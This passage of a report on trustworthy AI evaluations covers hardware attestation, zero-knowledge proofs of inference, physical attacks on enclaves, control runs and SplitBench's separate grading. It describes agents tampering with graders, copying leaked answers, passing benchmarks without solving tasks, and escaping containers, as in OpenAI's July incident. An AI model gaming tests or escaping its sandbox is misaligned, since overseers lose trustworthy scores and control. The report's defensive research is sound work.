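| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for processor cores outside the enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Its protection slowed the model by only 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the price. The rest of the difference came from running without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, an agent task of 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. The researchers expect that GPUs with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

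The GPU ran the uncompressed model with a different context size, which may explain its higher accuracy. The gap also points to a weakness in the compression step, where the attestation proves that the compressed model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike. An audit of the compressed model may therefore not hold for the full one.

Later work uses GPUs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines Intel TDX with an H100 to attest evaluation, fine-tuning and conversations, with a measured overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Training data is often too large for protected memory, and the training program reads it in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on the order. This could help with a problem that build records leave open, because an outsider could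 check which data a training run used without repeating the run. An agent's training environments would be harder to cover because they generate new data throughout the run.

### A closed model and a secret benchmark

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test to use both a company's closed model and another organization's secret questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of data. The new test ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

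Each side also had code that it did not want to show the other. Either side could therefore hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list. For example, a function that adds two tables of numbers can be on the list because it cannot send the questions to anyone. However, Gemini depended on Google's own unpublished functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that some code would not be inspected.

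The trial's other weaknesses also involve trust in Google. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the operating system in the TEE because its build requires private signing keys, and Google's own service checks and signs the attestation report. TEEs are supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against them, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. This is still more secure than sending the questions through an ordinary API, where Google would receive them as plain text. Using a different cloud provider and an independent verification service would make the evidence more convincing.

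The paper reports no scores or running times. Its figure of less than 5% overhead comes from an earlier NVIDIA article. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle was the human work of legal agreements and code review. They want to extend the method to groups of many GPUs, which the largest models need.

### Cryptographic proofs of results

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs or requiring trust in a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then proves for each response that the committed model produced it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate such proofs for evaluation results across a range of real models. The weights stayed secret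 but the test inputs were public, so the method does not hide the questions from the developer, which a TEE can do.

Proofs for language models now take much less computation than they used to, but still much more than running the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that does not hide the weights. The table compares both with the older zkLLM. The zkLLM measurements are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve measurements are from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

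| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Cost of proving | 388 seconds for one inference | about 72 times normal inference per GPU, 94 times under the heaviest load | 41–50 times normal inference, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
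| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Weights stay secret | yes | yes | no |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things. Solberg, who has a competing system, notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most probable next one. Sable's proofs cover a whole response, including the random choices between tokens. But about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

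An exact proof also requires a slightly different model. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal numbers, and the results can change with the hardware or the number of requests in a batch. Both new systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original had the same most probable token in 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two task benchmarks. A proven score applies only to the whole-number version, so a developer would have to offer that version to customers or show that the difference does not matter.

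*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that requires less computation. It commits to all the intermediate values of a model's computation but checks only a sample of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and each check takes 12 milliseconds, but a check reveals the sampled values and weights and could miss a small manipulation.

For agent evaluations, the larger problem is that these proofs cover only the model. They can show that the model answered a certain prompt, but not that an error message in the prompt came from a real test run. A full proof for a SWE-bench task would also have to cover Python, the project's tests and the grader. FlashProve's published measurements use 1,024 tokens and Sable's at most 16,384, while an agent's context can be far longer. Attesting the environment with a TEE and using proofs only for selected model responses would be more practical.

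### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of these products. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which affected Intel's older SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP and needed equipment costing between $50 and $1,000. A third attack, TEE.fail, worked against Intel TDX and the latest protections in SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines.

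An attacker with such a key can sign a report for software that is not running. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's GPU protection, so that AI programs could run without any TEE. An auditor would receive a valid signature and the expected register value for a run on an ordinary machine. Refusing outdated firmware would not help, since updated machines were vulnerable too.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Keysight confirms that confidential computing has always excluded such attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude them. But customers may not know this. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes exaggerated promises by companies that use TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. That is no longer a safe assumption for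 TDX and SEV-SNP, although the reports do not list the Nitro Enclaves in the team's prototype among the affected products.

Other weaknesses do not require opening a server. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that recovered users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine without breaking the encryption. In an evaluation, this could expose secret test questions but would not let an attacker forge a score. Expected values can also be out of date. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, some platforms still counted as trusted in 2022 months after researchers had disclosed their vulnerabilities.

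### Auditors, laboratories and operators

Outside auditors have the most to gain from hardware attestation, because without it they often have to take the laboratory's word for what it ran. But they are also the most exposed to physical attacks on the hardware if the laboratory owns the servers. A laboratory willing to falsify a score could afford the equipment, though it would also need skilled staff who would keep quiet. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing a data center that the laboratory does not control. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware itself the biggest problem, and better software would not solve it. For now, attestation makes cheating harder and rules out many honest mistakes, but a high-stakes decision should not rest on it alone.

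Physical attacks matter less when a laboratory checks its own sandboxes, because it does not have to treat itself as a possible attacker. Attestation would let it confirm automatically that hundreds of machines had started the intended kernel, container software and image, and detect whether an intruder had replaced any of them. It also costs relatively little, because most task containers do not need a GPU. In a paper on confidential inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic include attestation of the running software among the guarantees that a service provider should offer. Attestation would not have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations if the network rules were set outside the attested machine. It also would not reveal flaws in genuine software, such as OpenAI's package mirror, because those flaws do not change any hash.

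Operators who run agents for customers can use attestation to decide which sandboxes receive keys. The credential broker would release a key only after the sandbox sent a valid report for an approved image, so a sandbox with altered software would not receive one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the same idea to guardrails, programs that check an agent's inputs or outputs, so that users can verify that the operator is running an unmodified one. Even an unmodified guardrail may miss a harmful action. Operators also have to update the list of approved images with every release and remove versions found to have flaws. A sandbox with the vulnerable release of Docker's credential broker would have passed attestation as long as that release stayed on the list.

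## Control runs and separate grading

Build records and attestation reports describe which software an environment contains. Evaluators can also test how the environment behaves by running tasks whose correct results they know. Such a control run requires no help from whoever built the image, and it can expose a fault in a component even when the component's hash matches the expected value.

### Running the reference solution

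Most coding benchmarks include a reference solution for each task, often the fix that the project's developers wrote. Before testing an agent, the evaluator runs this solution through the harness, and it should pass. SWE-bench has a built-in "gold" option for this, and Harbor has an "oracle" agent that needs no language model.

If the reference solution fails, an agent's correct work would probably fail too. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to writing Terminal-Bench-style tasks, gives two common causes: a broken set-up, such as a missing package, and a mistake in the solution itself.

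SWE-bench's maintainers first assumed that conda environments would make results repeatable. In April 2024 they began specifying package versions, but results still varied with the platform and the user's settings, so they gave each task its own Docker image. Their *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), which announced the change in June, reports that the reference solutions consistently passed on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

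The announcement doesn't name or explain the other five tasks. The word "consistently" doesn't make clear whether their reference solutions always failed or only sometimes. Either way, an agent that found the right fix could still fail these tasks, so even a perfect agent could not count on scoring above 99.8%. A 0.2-point error hardly matters when comparing models. A reference run can identify a faulty task without explaining the fault. Someone would have to read the logs to learn whether a package, a test or the machine caused the failures.

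A pass on the other 2,289 tasks is also limited evidence, because it tests only one correct solution per task. In the earlier example, a faulty package made the grader reject 10% of correct Django solutions. If the grader rejected them at random, about 85 of the 850 Django reference solutions would fail, and the evaluator would notice. But if it rejected only solutions written in a style that the project's developers never use, all 850 could pass.

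Reviewers found a similar problem in SWE-bench Pro while selecting hard tasks for Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*. The tests required exact labels and log messages that the instructions didn't mention. The developers' fix presumably passes because it contains them, but an agent's equally good fix fails without them. About a third of the hardest candidate tasks, which came from more than 30 benchmarks, were broken in some way.

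A reference run also doesn't include the work an agent does before it has a solution, so it probably wouldn't have shown that Terminal-Bench's strict memory limits killed some containers while agents were still installing packages.

### Running an agent that does nothing

An agent that changes nothing leaves the task unsolved, so it should fail. If it passes, according to Abundant AI, it's usually because the task doesn't call its tests properly or the tests don't fail when they should. A do-nothing run could also have caught the problem with SWE-bench's JavaScript tasks, where the grader could have counted every test as passed if the browser never started.

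The expected failure is little evidence on its own, because every run fails in a completely broken environment. The evaluator therefore needs both runs, and even together they can miss tests that accept wrong solutions. The tests for one CRUST-Bench task that the Harbor-Index reviewers rejected never checked whether the agent's program had carried out the required computation.

A do-nothing agent also doesn't look for leaked answers, so evaluators have to examine what real agents do to find such problems. In FeatureBench, the agent's container included a clean copy of the reference implementation, which stronger models copied. For Harbor-Index, an AI model reviewed runs inside a fresh copy of each task's sandbox and decided whether each pass or fail was genuine. After several rounds of repairs, the model classified 9 of 1,414 runs as exploiting the grader and 39 as wrongly failed.

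### Repeating a sample in a second environment

The evaluator can next repeat part of the evaluation in an environment that someone else built, or build a second one on other machines with packages from another source. It makes sense to start by regrading saved patches, because this removes the randomness of the model. In the Django example, the fault wrongly rejected 51 of 2,294 patches. If the evaluator regrades 100 randomly chosen patches in an environment without the fault, the chance of including at least one of the 51 is

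1 − (1 − 51/2,294)^100 ≈ 0.89.

If the tests otherwise give the same result every time, a single changed grade shows that the environments differ. Two new runs of the whole benchmark would cost far more and be less conclusive, because the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, while the fault shifts the score by 2.2 points. However, only new runs can detect faults that change what the agent does.

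Epoch AI had to leave out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, although SWE-bench's own reference check found problems with only five tasks in the whole benchmark. Some of the 16 had tests that needed network access. Most of them worked elsewhere, and agents had solved 11 at least once in runs on SWE-bench's own leaderboard. Anthropic had also been leaving out some tasks, but it later fixed them and used all 500. Leaving out the 16 tasks would have lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

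Rebuilt images can differ much more. In a Hugging Face discussion, one user reported trying to rebuild 100 images from the first SWE-rebench. About 30 failed to build, and about 20 of the remaining 70 failed their tests. This is only one person's experience, and part of the problem may have been on the user's side.

If two environments give different results, the evaluator still has to find out which one is wrong. Matching results don't rule out a shared fault, because both builds could have installed the same bad package from PyPI or used programs built with the same altered compiler.

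### Comparing logs and digests

A score can stay the same while the environment changes, so evaluators should also compare the records of different runs. Useful records include image digests, package lists, the harness version, the names of the tests that ran, how long they took and the number of infrastructure errors. SWE-bench's harness keeps build logs and evaluation logs in separate folders. When a job submitted to Harbor's hosted service uses a tag such as "latest", Harbor stores the version the tag pointed to at the time. It also fixes the version of an agent it installs from a package manager, so all of a job's runs use the same release even if an update comes out partway through.

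This comparison is good at finding changes, but it misses faults that were there from the first run. It also can't show whether a change matters. If the agent or a compromised package can write to a log, that log may be false, so the harness should record digests and network requests from outside the container.

The table applies all four checks to faults of kinds that have come up before.

| Fault | Reference solution | Do-nothing agent | Second environment | Logs and digests |
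|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image lacks a library that the tests import | found | missed | found if the second image has it | found if an earlier image had it |
| The tests never start, and the grader counts them as passed | missed | found | found if the tests start there | found if someone reads the test log |
| The image contains later Git history | missed | missed | perhaps found, if the second image lacks it and agents score lower there | missed if the history was always there |
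| The memory limit is too strict | probably missed | missed | found if the limits differ and agents run in both | found if the log records killed containers |
| The base image contains the xz backdoor | missed | missed | missed if both use the same Debian packages | found only after others have identified the bad versions |

### Faults that appear only sometimes

A fault can pass all four checks if it appears only under certain conditions. If it affects 5% of runs at random, three reference runs, the number SWE-rebench V2 used, have a 14% chance of revealing it. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance.

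Repeating control runs doesn't help if they never create the conditions that trigger a fault. The compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025, for example, appeared only with certain batch sizes. Control runs are short, involve no language model and often run alone on a machine, so they will miss faults that appear only after several hours or under heavy load. A deliberately altered component might also behave normally during anything that looks like a check.

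Evaluators can reduce this risk by scheduling control runs among the real ones, on the same machines and with the same number of containers running in parallel. The conditions will still differ, because a reference solution doesn't use the environment the way an agent does over hundreds of commands.

### When the agent can change what grades it

These checks also reveal little about what happens to the environment once an agent starts working. A digest does not cover the container's writable layer, where an agent with enough privileges can change almost anything it sees. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the tests then run in that same container, so the agent's changes can affect the results even if the image has a perfect build record. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes an exploit in which an agent alters a tool that the test set-up uses afterward, and the tests report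 success whether or not the agent has solved the task.

This weakness is common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, ran BenchJack, an automated auditing tool, on ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task.

One remedy is to grade in a different container. Since May 2026, Harbor (2026) has let task authors run the tests in a separate sandbox. Harbor copies only the files that the author lists, so changes the agent made elsewhere in its container are not carried over. The sandbox can have its own memory limit and packages, which authors can install in advance so that an unreliable download doesn't disrupt grading. Harbor can't copy a running program, though, so this method doesn't suit a task that asks for a working server. The *Environment variables* page in Harbor's current documentation labels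 the separate sandbox as the default.

A separate sandbox is only a partial fix, because the tests usually have to run the agent's code, which can then interfere with them. SWE-bench's harness has the same weakness, because a patch can influence the log the grader reads. Houlamy and colleagues cite a study that moved Terminal-Bench graders to clean containers and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker, which could read the grading code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

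### How SplitBench grades

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues presented in November 2026, also separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks asks the agent to extend a small programming language so that a program can take every second letter of a text. For "abcdef", the answer should be "ace". SplitBench grades the work as follows:

1. When the agent has finished, SplitBench stops its environment and collects the files that the agent changed in certain folders. It ignores any changes to the project's test files.
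2. It copies the collected files onto a fresh copy of the task's original image.
3. For each test, or group of tests that belong together, it starts a new environment without network access and sends in the inputs, such as "abcdef", but not the expected answers.
4. A small program in that environment runs the agent's code on the inputs and returns the outputs.
5. A grader outside the environment checks the size and format of the outputs, compares them with the expected answers and decides whether the agent passes.

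Even if the agent's code takes over the whole test environment, it can't pass by falsely reporting that all tests passed, because the grader accepts only values. To pass, the code has to return "ace" without having seen that answer.

Separate grading also limits the damage from a compromised package in the test environment. The package could still make correct work fail, but to make wrong work pass, it would usually have to produce the right outputs itself.

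### Converted tasks and attacks

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks: 68 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Of the other 22 tasks, 14 did not fit the design, for example because they required a running service or set a speed target. Two more were dropped because their reference solutions failed the original tests.

AI agents converted the tasks at a median cost of about $10 each. A second agent checked each conversion and found mistakes in 173 of the 180. Every conversion then had to pass an extended set of control runs. As usual, the reference solution had to pass and an unchanged environment had to fail. In addition, plausible wrong solutions had to get the same result from the old and new graders, and attempts to tamper with the grading had to fail. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 tampering attempts,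 and SplitBench's graders accepted none.

To test whether the new graders were otherwise equivalent, the researchers had two AI agents attempt the tasks and graded the same files with both the original and new graders. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed test files or added its own, which only the original grader used. In another five, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passed. The 98.7% figure excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of a conversion error. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower agreement to 98.2%.

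The researchers then told another agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to pass each task without solving it. It tried once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had the expected answers.

| Outcome | With the design only | With the grading code too |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
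| Passed using answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by returning the right outputs without the required implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The weak tests were in 34 of the 180 tasks. One task is to count the tokens in a dataset, but its test never checks that the answer file contains only one number. SplitBench keeps the original tests, including these weaknesses. The original graders accepted 40 of the 47 attempts that passed because of weak tests.

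The researchers also tried the attacks on the original graders. Of the 96 completed attempts, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it regraded them. However, the model's safeguards interfered with 264 of the 360 planned attempts, so the comparison is only rough.

No attempt passed SplitBench by exploiting a flaw, which is encouraging, but the test used only one model and one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. The instructions also prohibited attacks on the container, the network controls and the host. In 87 of the DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still accepts the original test program's report on whether existing features work. An agent could forge that report, though it would still have to return correct values for the new feature.

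### What SplitBench still trusts

SplitBench relies on Docker to enforce the operator's limits, so a container escape would defeat every barrier between the agent and the expected answers. In OpenAI's July incident, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine running it. SplitBench could use virtual machines instead, but it would then depend on the hypervisor.

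It also relies on the benchmark's authors to have written sound tests and correct answers, and on the people or agents who convert the tasks to have made no mistakes. In one of the two conversion errors that the attacker exploited, a comment in the grading code revealed the expected answer, which a careful human reader would have noticed.

Finally, SplitBench's protections depend on the security of its own components, such as the programs that read the agent's outputs and control its network access. During one conversion, the reviewing agent found that a grader reserved memory according to a number that the evaluated agent's code supplied, which could have exhausted the host's memory. The researchers then limited the memory of every grader. The network controls can restrict which services an agent contacts but not what it does there, so they would not have prevented the misuse of OpenAI's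 package mirror.

SplitBench starts both the agent's environment and the test environments from the task's original image, so an altered image would affect both. Pinning, build records and rebuilds help guard against that, and can also confirm that the operator has genuine copies of SplitBench, Docker and the benchmark's tests. These build and provenance checks would not detect a test that accepts wrong work. Houlamy and colleagues plan to publish every successful attack so that the benchmarks' maintainers can repair the affected tasks.
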